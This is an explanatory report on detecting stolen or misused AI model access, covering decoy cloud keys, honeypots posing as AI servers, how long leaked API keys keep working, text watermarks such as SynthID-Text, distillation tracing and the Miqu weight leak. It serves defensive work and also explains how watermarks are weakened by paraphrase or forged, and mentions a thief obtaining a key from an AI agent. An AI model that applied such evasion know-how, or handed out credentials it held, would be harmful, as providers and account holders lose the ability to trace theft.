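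The agencies also advise providers to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, so that the data is less useful for training. This would make false links more harmful, because an honest customer can appeal a mistaken ban but may never find out that their answers were made slightly worse. A provider should therefore want much stronger evidence before altering answers than before asking a customer to verify their identity.

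Providers have a fair reason to keep their evidence private, since publishing the signals they use to link accounts would help operators avoid detection. They could still let an outside auditor check a random sample of linked accounts against the original logs, payment records and identity documents. If the auditor checked 300 of the 24,000 accounts Anthropic linked and found none linked by mistake, the auditor could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%, or fewer than 240 accounts. Anthropic could publish that result without revealing its signals.

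## Decoy keys and deliberately exposed servers

Providers struggle to link accounts because operators hide among honest customers. A canary credential, or decoy key, has no legitimate users, so an attempt to use it usually means that someone gained unauthorized access to the place where it was stored, or got the key from someone who had.

Many canary credentials are keys to Amazon's cloud, AWS, which thieves often want for the AI models on Bedrock.

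### How a decoy key works

A defender makes and uses a decoy AWS key in four steps:

1. Create a login in a cloud account that does no other work, and attach a rule that denies every action.
2. Generate a key for that login. Amazon issues it like any other key, so it looks real.
3. Put the key where an intruder would look for credentials but no employee or program needs it, and write down the location.
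4. Watch Amazon's logs for attempts to use the key, and send an alert when one appears.

An alert can give the time, the network address, the program that made the request and a rough location, according to *Plant honeytokens*. For tracing, the most useful detail is which decoy the thief used. If each decoy sits in only one place, the alert identifies the place that leaked. Thinkst's instructions for a free decoy, *AWS API Keys Canarytoken*, therefore recommend attaching a comment that records where the key will go.

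The software company Grafana Labs used decoys to catch an intruder. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* describes placing separate decoys in individual code repositories and another covering the whole organization. When the intruder tried a decoy, the alert showed staff the exact entry point, and they contained the intrusion before anyone changed code or reached customer data.

A company can also leave a decoy in a vendor's system. In an example from Atlassian, a customer stores what look like master keys to its cloud account with a vendor. If someone breaks into the vendor's system and tries the keys, the customer gets an alert, perhaps before the vendor notices or admits the breach. An AI lab could do the same with its evaluators and data-labeling vendors.

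Storage that holds model weights is another good place for a decoy. A thief can run copied weights without sending requests to the lab, so the lab's best chance to detect the theft is while it is happening. The lab could leave a decoy key beside the weights, or a decoy model file that raises an alarm when anyone opens it. Copying one terabyte over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 2.2 hours, so the lab could still interrupt the theft if the alarm came half an hour after the start. But an intruder who knows which file to take will never open the decoy. Backup software that reads every file would set off the alarm each night unless the lab excluded it.

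### Why false alarms are rare

Nobody triggers a decoy key by guessing it. The secret part of an AWS key has 40 characters, which allows more than 10⁷¹ combinations even if each character is a letter or digit.

Real API keys are random, so a random decoy looks just like one. Decoy passwords lack this advantage. A website can store several passwords for each user, only one of them real, and raise an alarm when someone logs in with one of the others. An outsider who is merely guessing may enter a decoy that resembles the real password, which raises the alarm even though nobody has breached the site. But if the decoys don't resemble the real password, someone who steals the list can pick it out. *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy* (2023) finds it far from clear that any way of generating decoys avoids both problems.

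Security tools are the main source of false alarms. Some programs search files for credentials and test whether each one works. Such tests are common enough that Thinkst adds a note to alerts that seem to come from TruffleHog, a popular scanner of this kind, as its page *Why am I seeing this note?* explains. A contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center posted decoy AWS keys on GitHub and got alerts within minutes. Almost all came from a single company, and there were so many that the contributor turned the alerts off.

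A decoy key in public code is a poor alarm because strangers will almost certainly find it. It is more useful for measuring how quickly they do. In a private repository, even a test of the key by a harmless scanner is worth investigating, unless the company runs the scanner itself.

Alerts can also arrive late or not at all. Amazon's logging can delay them by 2 to 30 minutes, according to Thinkst, and some attempts to use a key don't appear in the usual log. Thinkst's *A "Safety Net" for AWS Canarytokens* (2022) describes using Amazon's report of when each key was last used as a backup. Amazon produces this report at most once every four hours, so it is better for confirming a theft than for stopping one.

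### How many decoys are enough?

Suppose an intruder finds 20 real keys and 5 decoys, can't tell them apart and tries 3 at random. The chance that all three are real is:

20/25 × 19/24 × 18/23 = 0.496

The chance of an alarm is therefore about 50%. If the intruder tries 10 keys, it rises to 94%. Adding decoys helps most against an intruder who tries only a few:

| Keys tried | Chance of an alarm with 5 decoys | Chance of an alarm with 20 decoys |
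|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 88% |
| 10 | 94% | Over 99.9% |

Intruders rarely choose keys at random. Many use software that tests every key it finds, so a decoy among them will almost certainly trigger an alarm. A more careful intruder may pick the key with the most promising name, so the defender should give decoys attractive names too.

Intruders can recognize some decoys. Ayrey (2024), in *TruffleHog Now Detects AWS Canaries without setting them off*, announced that the TruffleHog scanner could identify decoys from one free service without using them. Paid and self-hosted versions of the service were protected against the technique. If the intruder in the example could rule out 3 of the 5 decoys, the chance of an alarm after three tries would fall from 50% to 26%.

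Attackers may also recognize decoys that haven't been maintained. If a company replaces its real keys every month, a decoy that hasn't changed for three years will look odd beside them. Tracebit's *Deploying effective canary AWS credentials* warns against manually placing a few decoys on important systems without planning how to maintain them.

The larger weakness is that someone who already holds a working key may never touch a decoy. The METR thief got a working key from an AI agent, so a decoy elsewhere on the server would have helped only if the thief had looked for more keys. The outsiders who used Mythos Preview through a contractor's access had even less reason to try a stray key.

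### How quickly strangers try a leaked key

Several researchers have leaked keys on purpose and timed how quickly someone tried to use them. In 2025, the security company Entro posted AWS keys on GitHub, the text-sharing site Pastebin and Reddit forums for developers. Cabra reports in *LLMjacking in the Wild* that the first attempt to use a key came after 17 minutes on average, and after 9 minutes at the fastest. Entro did not say how many keys it leaked, so the average could be based on very few.

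Unlike most decoys, Entro's keys worked, although Entro limited what they could do. Intruders looked up how much the account was spending and which AI models it could reach. They then tried hundreds of times to run models, but the limits blocked every attempt.

For *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026), Codatus put one AWS key in each of 75 GitHub repositories and made the repositories public for periods from 60 seconds to 12 hours. The earliest use of a key came at 6 minutes, and most first uses came at around 8 minutes.

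Outsiders used the keys 139 times, but 126 of those uses were by a single operation that only checked whether the keys still worked. That operation tried keys from 32 repositories. A security scanner tested keys from 8, and a third group explored the accounts behind keys from 2. Even if these groups never overlapped, they tried keys from at most 42 of the 75 repositories. The 8-minute figure therefore covers only keys that somebody tried, which excludes the keys in at least 33 repositories.

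Of the uses, 38 came after the repository had been made private again. GitHub reported the keys to Amazon, but Amazon did not remove their most dangerous permissions until 4.5 to 9 hours after the keys became public.

The Entro and Codatus delays include the time a thief needs to find the key. CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) measures only the time between a thief reading a key and someone using it, based on decoy AWS keys on a server that looked like part of an AI system. In six cases over five days in May, this took 30 to 105 seconds, and in a seventh it took 37 minutes. Some of the machines that used the keys had never visited the server, so thieves were evidently passing keys on within seconds. Someone was still testing one of the keys at least 17 hours after the server closed.

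*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes an even shorter gap between the theft of credentials and their first use. hrbrmstr is a security researcher who helps run a small group of honeypots. On August 29, one of them gave 17 sets of AWS credentials to a machine in Tokyo. Within ten seconds, the machine was sending requests to the cheapest generative model Amazon sells, and Amazon refused them all. The same software searched for files where popular programming tools keep OpenAI and Anthropic keys. A machine in Brussels repeated the ten-second pattern on September 3, but the honeypots' own logs don't show that theft, so its timing is less certain.

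| Experiment | Where the keys were | Keys in the sample | Time to first use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabra | GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit | Not published | 17 minutes on average after posting |
| Codatus | GitHub | 75 | Usually about 8 minutes after posting, if anyone tried the key |
| CyberDesserts | Decoy AI server | 7 cases | 30 to 105 seconds after a thief read the key, with one at 37 minutes |
| hrbrmstr | Decoy web servers | 52 sets of credentials | About 10 seconds after the theft, in two cases |

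hrbrmstr argues that this speed helps the defender, because the alert arrives before the attacker has finished. That is likely in a long intrusion. In a quick theft, a logging delay of 2 to 30 minutes could easily bring the alert too late, though some alerts are much faster. In the first case that CyberDesserts recorded, the alert went out 48 seconds after the thief read the key.

AI providers could avoid the delay by planting decoy keys to their own services, since they see every request as it arrives. They could also use a decoy to find real stolen keys. In the Codatus experiment, one operation used two network addresses to test keys from 32 repositories. If one of those keys had been a provider's decoy, the provider could have searched its logs for the same addresses and found the other 31 keys. It would still have to check them before telling their owners, because an address may belong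 to a security company or a shared proxy.

### Servers built to attract attackers

A honeypot records more than a decoy key because the attacker interacts with a whole server. From December 2025 to January 2026, Pillar Security ran one that imitated common mistakes in setting up AI systems. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports that it captured 35,000 attack sessions and that the company traced some of them to a site that resells access.

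Pillar's figures for the duration and the daily rate don't agree. Its detailed report gives 40 days and an average of 972 sessions a day, but 35,000 sessions over 40 days would be 875 a day. Pillar's shorter blog post gives the daily rate without the 40 days, and Pillar doesn't explain the difference in either version. At 972 a day, 35,000 sessions would take only 36 days, so the honeypot may have been offline for four days, or the daily rate may cover a shorter period. The gap is only about 10%, so it matters little.

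Not all of the 35,000 sessions were attempts to steal model access. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for servers that connect AI models to a company's files and databases. Cohen and Fogel treat this campaign as the work of a different group, probably preparing to move deeper into victims' networks.

An academic experiment, *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), gives a better idea of who visits such servers. The researchers imitated Ollama, a program for running open models on one's own computer. By default, Ollama doesn't require a login, so anyone who finds an exposed server can use its models. The researchers put two decoys in a commercial cloud and two on a university network, none of which ran a model. The simpler decoys sent fixed replies, and the others could also repeat a phrase or do basic arithmetic. All four waited before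 answering, as a real model would.

In 84 days, the four decoys recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 network addresses. Most visitors were programs searching for servers and listing the models on them, though some tried to take over the server or use up its resources. A typical address sent two or three requests to a decoy, while the busiest sent 63,690, or 22% of the total, so a large number of "attacks" can come from very few people. About 65% of the addresses contacted only one of the four decoys, so an organization with a single decoy would probably miss much of the activity.

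These experiments are good evidence about attackers who search the whole internet. Such attackers mostly use automated tools, try keys within minutes and often want AI access in particular. The experiments provide little evidence about a spy targeting one lab, who has no reason to visit a random server or pick up a key from Pastebin.

The time before a honeypot is first used shows how soon misuse can begin, but not how quickly a lab would notice a stolen key. A honeypot has no legitimate users, so its owner can treat every visitor as suspicious, whereas a lab would have to find the same requests among millions from paying customers.

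### The xAI key: a warning without a response

In 2025, an xAI employee exposed a key on GitHub that still worked 59 days after GitGuardian's warning. That is about 5,000 times the average time before someone tried one of Entro's decoy AWS keys. Thieves had plenty of time to try the xAI key, though they may be less interested in xAI keys than in AWS keys.

The warning was an automated message to the employee. GitGuardian looked at the case again only after Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys publicized the leak on LinkedIn. As KrebsOnSecurity reported, xAI's security team then told GitGuardian to report the problem through xAI's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding flaws.

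The leak had been detected by March 2, but the response took another two months. The employee may have missed the email or not understood it. Neither the employee nor xAI answered questions from KrebsOnSecurity. When much the same information reached people whose job was to act on it, action followed within hours. A company that receives such alerts should send them to its security team as well as to the person who made the mistake.

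xAI could also have acted without asking any customer, because it was both the provider and the employer of the account holder. Automatic deactivation, which Anthropic uses for its keys on GitHub, would have removed the need for anyone to read an email. It can break a working product, but that seems a small price when the key opens unreleased models, some of them apparently trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla.

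Another xAI key leaked soon afterwards. On July 13, 2025, Marko Elez, a US government employee linked to Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, uploaded to GitHub a script containing a key to 52 models, according to *Marko Elez DOGE API Key Leak Exposes Access to 52 LLMs* (Apostol, 2025).

### How long leaked keys keep working

Leaked credentials often keep working for as long as the xAI key did. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) describes a January 2026 retest of credentials that had worked when the company first found them in public code. Of those from 2022, 64% still worked, as did 66% from 2023, 70% from 2024 and 77% from 2025.

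These percentages cover every kind of credential. GitGuardian also counted 1,275,105 leaked credentials for AI services in 2025, 81% more than the year before. Applying the 77% figure to that count would not give a reliable estimate of how many AI keys still work, because AI keys may not last as long as other credentials. Many of the counted credentials also open search tools or databases used alongside models rather than the models themselves.

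In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched about 10 million websites as they appeared in September 2025 and found 1,037 strings that looked like OpenAI keys, of which 181 worked. Most of the others had apparently been real keys that their owners had since revoked or replaced. The 17% that worked can't be compared directly with GitGuardian's 77%, because GitGuardian followed keys that worked at the start, whereas the website search also picked up keys that had stopped working long before.

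Across the 14 services the researchers checked, working keys had been public for an average of 12 months. OpenAI keys had been public for less time, partly because the service is newer than most of the others.

The researchers then emailed the owners and checked the keys every day. Within two weeks, the number of keys on the websites fell by 50%, but the number that worked fell by only 26%. OpenAI's customers were the quickest to clean up their websites, removing 71% of the exposed keys, but many did not revoke them. Nearly six months after the emails, 660 of the original 1,175 working keys, or 56%, still worked.

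An earlier test gave a similar result. Truffle Security's *Most publicly leaked keys are never revoked* tracked keys exposed on GitHub and found that 25% of developers revoked them within 31 days of exposure.

GitGuardian attributes these figures to companies copying one key into many programs and being afraid that replacing it will break them. A shortage of warnings can't explain the figures, since GitGuardian sent 2.5 million alert emails in 2025. A separate key for each project would reduce the risk of breaking programs when a key is replaced.

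Revoking a key may not stop it from working at once. In May 2026, *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (Leon, 2026) showed that deleted Google keys, including keys for Gemini, could keep working for about 23 minutes. At the rate of the $82,314 theft in February, that would add about $660 to the bill. Google first declined to fix the problem, then reopened the report on May 22 as a top-priority bug. Until a provider can guarantee immediate revocation, an account holder should keep watching the log after deleting a key and treat the theft as contained only when requests with that key start to fail.

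## SynthID-Text: what a watermark in a model's output can show

Request logs, bills and decoy keys record attempts to use a model. Sometimes the only evidence is the model's output, such as a batch of fraudulent emails. If the provider watermarks its model's text, it can test whether the model probably wrote the emails, even if nobody logged the requests. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Google built into its Gemini chatbots in 2024, was apparently the first text watermark to reach millions of users. Anthropic now uses a version of it.

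### How a green list marks text

A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. A text watermark changes the draw. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a simple way to do this, which repeats four steps for each token:

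1. Combine the previous token with a secret key to get a seed, a number that fixes what a random number generator will produce.
2. Use the generator to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, here of equal size.
3. Raise the probabilities of the green tokens.
4. Draw the next token.

The lists change at every step, so no word is always green and readers notice nothing odd. Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens in a text without running the model. In a text of T tokens, about half should be green by chance, and the test measures how far the count exceeds that:

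z = (green tokens − T/2) / √(T/4)

Suppose 130 tokens in a text of 200 are green. Chance alone would give 100 on average, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07, so z = 30 / 7.07 = 4.24. About one unmarked text in 90,000 scores that high. That is strong evidence that a single suspicious email is watermarked, but a company that scanned a million unmarked texts would still get about 11 false matches.

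Because the provider chose the key at random, it can calculate this error rate in advance. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such keyed tests with tests that look for similarity to a known model, such as LLMmap. The auditors of the reseller gateways, who used LLMmap, had to measure its error rate by experiment.

The calculation assumes that each token is a separate piece of evidence. An author who keeps repeating a phrase that happens to be green could trigger a false match, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase only once.

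Their own watermarks were stronger than the one in the example. They used a small model to generate about 500 passages of 200 tokens each. On average, 159.5 of the 200 tokens were green, which gives a z-score of 8.4. With a threshold of 4, which about 1 in 30,000 unmarked texts would exceed, they detected 98.4% of the passages. All the passages they missed were in the quarter where the model had the least choice of words. For instance, after "Barack", a model will almost always write "Obama", whichever list the word is on.

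A green list can also make the text slightly worse. Suppose a model gives the right word a probability of 95% and a wrong one 5%. The researchers' setting multiplied the relative probability of green tokens by about 7.4. Averaged over all the ways the two words could fall on the lists, the wrong word would then appear 9.7% of the time, nearly twice as often as before.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

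SynthID-Text avoids this by drawing several candidates from the model's own probabilities and using the key only to choose among them. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, illustrate the method with a three-round knockout tournament:

1. Combine the previous four tokens with the secret key to get a seed.
2. Use the seed to give every token in the vocabulary three scores, one for each round. Each score is 0 or 1.
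3. Draw eight candidates from the model's probabilities. A likely token may appear several times.
4. Pair the candidates at random. In each pair, the one with the higher first-round score goes through, and a random choice settles ties.
5. Pair the four winners by their second-round scores, then the last two by their third-round scores. The final winner becomes the next token.

To test a text, the detector recalculates the scores of its tokens and averages them. The average is about 0.5 for unmarked text and somewhat higher for marked text.

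A one-round tournament shows why the method preserves the model's probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) uses the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Suppose each has a probability of 50%, and the key scores "overcast" 1 and "grey" 0. The tournament draws two candidates and keeps the one with the higher score, so "grey" wins only if both candidates are "grey". This happens 25% of the time, which raises the probability of "overcast" to 75%. But after a different set of words, the key is equally likely to score "grey" higher, so over many sentences each word still appears half the time. Similarly, a word with a probability of 95% would appear 99.75% of the time when it scored higher than the alternative and 90.25% when it scored lower, for an average of 95%.

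Each token gives much less evidence when the model has little choice of what to write. In this one-round example, the chosen token has a score of 1 in 62.5% of cases when the two words are equally likely, but in only 52.4% when one has a probability of 95%. The text length a detector needs grows with the inverse square of the excess over 50%, so a text full of 95% choices would have to be about 28 times as long as one full of even choices. More rounds help, though each adds less than the one before. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30.

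Google tested the method on live traffic before adopting it. It sent a random share of Gemini users' requests to a watermarked model and an equal number to an ordinary one, then compared how often users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Across about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, both well within what chance would produce. In a smaller study, raters compared watermarked and ordinary answers to 3,000 questions side by side and showed no significant preference. In a speed test on an open model, each token took 0.57% longer to generate with the watermark.

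These results countered the objection that watermarking would annoy users or slow the model down. The researchers tested detection separately from the 20 million responses, on small open models with the false positive rate set to 1%. Newer models may be harder to watermark, because more capable models tend to concentrate probability on fewer choices for the next word.

### Who marks text in late 2026

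European law has made text watermarks common. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognize it, though systems already on the market had until December 2. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is a voluntary guide to meeting this duty. The Commission says 103 organizations had signed the part for providers by November 18, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

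According to the law firm Freshfields, the code calls for watermarks in free-form text of more than 200 tokens and leaves internal logs optional. Another law firm, Reed Smith, lists source code, translations and machine-to-machine output among the exclusions, which cover much of what people do with an API key.

The United States has no federal watermarking requirement, and California's law covers images, video and audio but not text, as the think tank CEPA explains. China's rules go further than the EU's.

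Anthropic now marks text from nearly all its current models worldwide. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models, and the marks also appear when customers reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Text generated through a stolen Amazon Bedrock account should therefore carry the watermark. The watermark may be unreliable on six older models if the user changes the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words.

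OpenAI's coverage is narrower. Its textGrain system marks eligible output from ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex for users in the EU, but API customers have to opt in, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*. If a customer has not opted in, a thief who uses the customer's key will presumably get unmarked text.

OpenAI has published a detection rate of about 80% for 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). At that false positive rate, scanning a million unwatermarked texts would produce about 10,000 false matches. If the strength of the evidence grows with the square root of passage length, as is usual, cutting the false positive rate to 1 in 100,000 while still catching 80% would require passages of about 520 tokens.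 Anthropic had published no error rates by mid-August, according to *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026).

Most account holders cannot run these tests. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, law enforcement, journalists and researchers, and for some companies that need it to comply with the law. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes a phased release that starts with researchers. Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher who proposed this family of watermarks in 2022, welcomed the EU law but was "disappointed" that the public still had no effective detector (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule*). A company that suspects a thief used its key to write scam emails would probably have to ask the provider or the police to test the emails.

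### Why a match does not prove a leak

Even a perfect test for Claude's watermark would show only that Claude helped to write a text. Millions of people are allowed to use Claude, and their text carries the same watermark as a thief's. If stolen keys produce 1 in every 10,000 of Claude's texts, a text that matches still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having come from a stolen key.

Anthropic promises that neither its watermark nor the watermark's key contains anything that could identify a user, an organization or a conversation.

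A watermark shared by all of a model's users is more informative when fewer people are allowed to use the model. If a lab gave an unreleased model its own watermark key and found that watermark in a stranger's blog post, it would have good reason to suspect that access had leaked, though an employee might only have pasted the text into an email. With a restricted model such as Mythos Preview, a match would narrow the source to the approved organizations and the people they had given access to, but it would not identify which of them leaked it.

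SynthID-Text's watermark does not help against someone who has copied the weights. The software that samples each token adds the watermark and leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who runs a copy with different software gets unmarked text. To recognize its weights, a developer has to put a mark in the weights themselves or rely on features the weights already have.

### A separate key for each account

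A watermark can trace a text to the account that produced it only if the mark differs between accounts. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes the green list as a "zero-bit" watermark, meaning that the test can only detect whether the mark is present. Identifying one of a million accounts takes about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The simplest way to get those bits is to give each account its own watermark key and test a suspicious text against every key. No provider appears to have announced such a system for text.

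Testing so many keys creates another base-rate problem. At a z-score threshold of 4.24, an innocent text would match about 11 of a million accounts by chance. Keeping the overall chance of a false match at 1% requires a false positive rate of 1 in 100 million per test, which corresponds to a threshold of about 5.6.

A longer text can reach this threshold. If 65% of tokens are green, as in the example with 130 out of 200, z is 0.3 × √T. It reaches 5.6 at about 350 tokens, or roughly 260 English words.

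| What the provider tests | Number of comparisons | z-score needed for a 1% overall error | Tokens needed at 65% green |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text against one key | 1 | 2.33 | 60 |
| One text against 1,000,000 keys | 1 million | 5.61 | 350 |
| 1,000,000 texts against 1,000,000 keys | 1 trillion | 7.65 | 650 |

Raising the number of comparisons from a million to a trillion less than doubles the required length. However, at the lengths in the table, only about half of the marked texts would pass, because some have fewer green tokens than average. To identify 95% of them among a million accounts, the provider would need about 570 tokens.

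Reseller gateways make this harder because they spread a customer's requests over many accounts. Suppose a customer assembles a 1,000-token report from five 200-token answers, each generated through a different stolen key. For any one of those keys, 130 of the 200 tokens in its own part would be green, and so would about 400 of the other 800 by chance. The whole report would score only 1.9 for that key. Testing each part separately would raise the score to 4.24, which is still too low for a search of a million accounts.

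A match identifies the account, but not the person using it. That would often be enough to find and revoke a stolen key. However, many companies publish text written by models, such as a chatbot's answers on a website. If a stranger copied one of those answers into a scam email, the match would point to the company even though nobody had stolen its key.

A provider that stores its model's answers could instead search them for the text. This may also find passages too short for a watermark test, but the provider has to keep every customer's text. A watermark still works after the provider has deleted the text, including for customers with zero data retention.

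The main objection to separate keys is privacy. They would let the provider, or a government that could compel its help, trace an anonymous pamphlet to the account used to draft it. Anthropic's promise not to do this seems right for a product used by the general public, especially now that the law requires marks and customers can't easily avoid them.

The case for separate keys is much stronger for contractors and outside evaluators who test a restricted model. They work for the lab or under an agreement with it, so the lab could tell them about the marks, and there are fewer of them. With 2,000 accounts, keeping the overall chance of a false match to 1% requires a z-score of 4.4, which a watermarked text reaches at about 220 tokens. If someone posted a long answer from an unreleased model on a forum, separate keys would give the lab a good chance of finding the login that produced it.

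### When there is little to test

A watermark can't reveal a leak if only the people misusing the access see the text. A thief may use the model to analyze stolen documents or answer private questions, and a buyer of resold access may never publish anything. Usage monitoring doesn't depend on what they publish, because every request reaches the provider.

A watermark leaves less evidence in code than in prose. A program may stop working if the model replaces one term with another, so the watermark can act only where the choice is arbitrary, such as in comments. Anthropic expects the watermark to have a negligible effect on the code itself. The outsiders who used Mythos Preview reportedly built simple websites, which might have contained little evidence of a watermark even if someone had found them. Factual answers and short replies also carry less evidence.

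Editing weakens the watermark. Rijo reported that OpenAI's detection rate for 200-token passages falls from about 80% to 17% when 25% of the words change. Each edit also disrupts the scores of the tokens after it, because the detector uses preceding tokens to compute each score. In SynthID-Text, a token's score depends on the token itself and the four before it. If edits changed 25% of tokens at random, only 0.75⁵, or 24%, of the tokens would still have all five intact. With a green list that uses one previous token, only two tokens need to be intact, and 56% of tokens would meet that condition.

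A watermark survives editing better in a long text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered a 1,000-token text in which every token was green. Someone who knew the lists and changed 200 tokens in the most damaging way would still leave a z-score of 6.3. But a complete paraphrase replaces nearly all the model's word choices, and Anthropic acknowledges that a full rewrite removes the mark.

A genuine watermark can also appear on a person's own work. Claude chooses every word when it translates, so its translation of someone's essay carries the watermark even though the ideas are the author's. Proofreading usually leaves fewer traces because most of the words remain the author's, but a heavy edit can leave enough to detect. An investigator therefore can't conclude from a match that the model invented the content.

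Forgery is a more serious problem for tracing. Someone who collects enough marked text may learn which words tend to follow others and imitate the pattern without the key. Dathathri and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of watermarks like theirs. A good imitation would score as high as real marked text, so a z-score of 5.6 rules out chance but not forgery. If each account had its own mark, a forger might imitate one to frame the account holder, so a provider should check a match against the account's request log before accusing anyone.

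### How a mark survives in another model

A developer who distills a watermarked model can copy the watermark unintentionally. If the watermarking key favors certain tokens after a given phrase, the training examples contain those tokens more often, and the new model learns to favor them too. The provider can then look for the watermark in the new model as well as in documents.

In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Tom Sander and colleagues trained models on text with a green-list watermark and then tested whether the models preferred green tokens. Xu, Robey and colleagues write in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) that the trained models had absorbed a diluted version of the watermark. The test worked better when the investigator had the exact training text, which a company accused of distillation is unlikely to hand over.

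Xu and colleagues tried to make the mark easier for the new model to absorb. They call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model that trains on them the student. A green list gives every green token the same boost, including many that the student will rarely have a reason to use. Their method uses a third model, the proxy, to estimate which tokens the student is likely to choose, and concentrates the boost on those:

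boost = q × (1 − L) for a green token
boost = −q × L for a red token

Here q is the proxy's probability for the token, and L is the total probability it gives to all green tokens. If L is 0.5, the score of a green token with a probability of 40% rises by 0.2, while the score of one with a probability of 1% rises by only 0.005. The score of a red token with a probability of 40% falls by 0.2.

To test a student, the investigator gives it n pieces of text and measures g, the average share of probability it puts on green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green and the student never trained on marked text, the chance of a result at least this high is no more than:

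p = exp(−2n × (g − 0.5)²)

For example, if g is 52% over 10,000 pieces of text, p is about 0.0003, or 1 in 3,000. With only 1,000 pieces, the same g gives a p of 0.45, which is almost no evidence. If the student's weights are not public, the investigator can sample the student's next token after each piece of text and count how many are green, but this takes more queries to reach the same confidence.

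The researchers tested the method on grade-school math problems, general conversation and short programs. In the main math experiment, a teacher model with 7 billion weights solved 7,473 problems, and a student model with 3 billion weights trained on its solutions. They trained 100 students on marked solutions for each kind of mark, and another 100 on unmarked solutions.

The most realistic test used only the students' answers, not their training data, and its proxy came from a different model family. At a threshold that none of the 100 unmarked students passed, the new method detected 55% of the students trained on marked text, compared with 24% for an ordinary green list. Zero false positives in 100 trials is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, so this result alone would be weak evidence for a public accusation. The formula for p gives a firmer limit on the false positive rate,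 and the rates in the experiment stayed below it.

The mark made the teacher's answers less accurate. At the strength used for this comparison, the teacher solved 67% of the math problems with the new method and 66% with the green list. With a weaker version of the new mark it solved about 80%, so the stronger version lowered accuracy by at least 13 percentage points. SynthID-Text had no measurable effect on quality, but its mark may be harder for a student to learn because it depends on the previous four tokens, whereas Xu and colleagues used two, and a student will see any particular run of four tokens much less often.

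No provider would accept a 13-point loss for all its customers. Xu and colleagues expect providers to mark only answers to requests they suspect are part of a distillation campaign. The student may then train on a mixture of marked and unmarked answers, and the researchers found that the evidence weakens as the marked share falls. A provider should use such a strong mark, like the altered answers that the US agencies recommended, only on accounts it has good evidence to link to a campaign.

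The test probably can't settle the accusations Anthropic made in February 2026. Anthropic announced its text watermark six months later, so the answers that it says the three Chinese labs collected were presumably unmarked. Later models could carry Claude's mark innocently, because marked text is now spreading across the web and developers train on web pages. The mark would show that a developer had trained on Claude's text, but not how the developer got it.

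A separate watermark key for the suspected accounts would give much better evidence. Suppose a provider links 300 accounts to one operator and marks only their answers with a new key. If a rival's next model produces that key's green tokens unusually often, the provider has connected the model to those accounts, which account linking cannot do by itself. But the accounts might belong to a reseller, and the rival might have bought the answers as a dataset without knowing where they came from. The provider would need payment records or other evidence to tell whether the rival had ordered them.

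## The leaked Mistral model: identifying a copy of the weights

A leaked copy of a model's weights is the model itself, unlike a distilled model, which only imitates another. In a well-known leak of weights around January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted the files of a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The same day, an anonymous user posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan.

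People who tried the model soon suspected it came from Mistral, a French AI company. VentureBeat reported that its prompt format, the layout it expects for a user's message, was the same as Mistral's. Maxime Labonne, a scientist at JPMorgan Chase, wondered whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". Quantizing a model means storing its weights with less precision so it can run on smaller computers. According to Dataconomy (2024), a user found on January 30 that Miqu's answers matched those of Mistral Medium, even in Russian. Mistral had not published the weights of Mistral Medium.

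Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak the next day. He said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantized and watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had trained that model from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published. Mensch's account opened a discussion titled *Might consider attribution* on the model's page, but he did not publicly demand that Hugging Face remove the files.

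### What the watermark did

Mistral has apparently never explained what the watermark was or whether it traced the leak. Mensch's statement did not name the customer or explain how Mistral had found the source. In the Hugging Face discussion, one user asked whether quantizing had removed the watermark. Mistral did not answer, but another user replied that Mistral itself had given its partners a quantized version.

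Mistral could recognize its own model without a watermark by comparing the leaked weights with the originals. But if every customer had received the same file, this comparison could not have shown whose copy had leaked. A different mark in each customer's copy could have identified the right one, but so could a confession or a delivery record showing that only one customer had that version. Mensch said that Mistral was working with "a few selected customers", so the company might have found the source by calling each of them. The case is therefore poor evidence that watermarks in weights can trace a leak.

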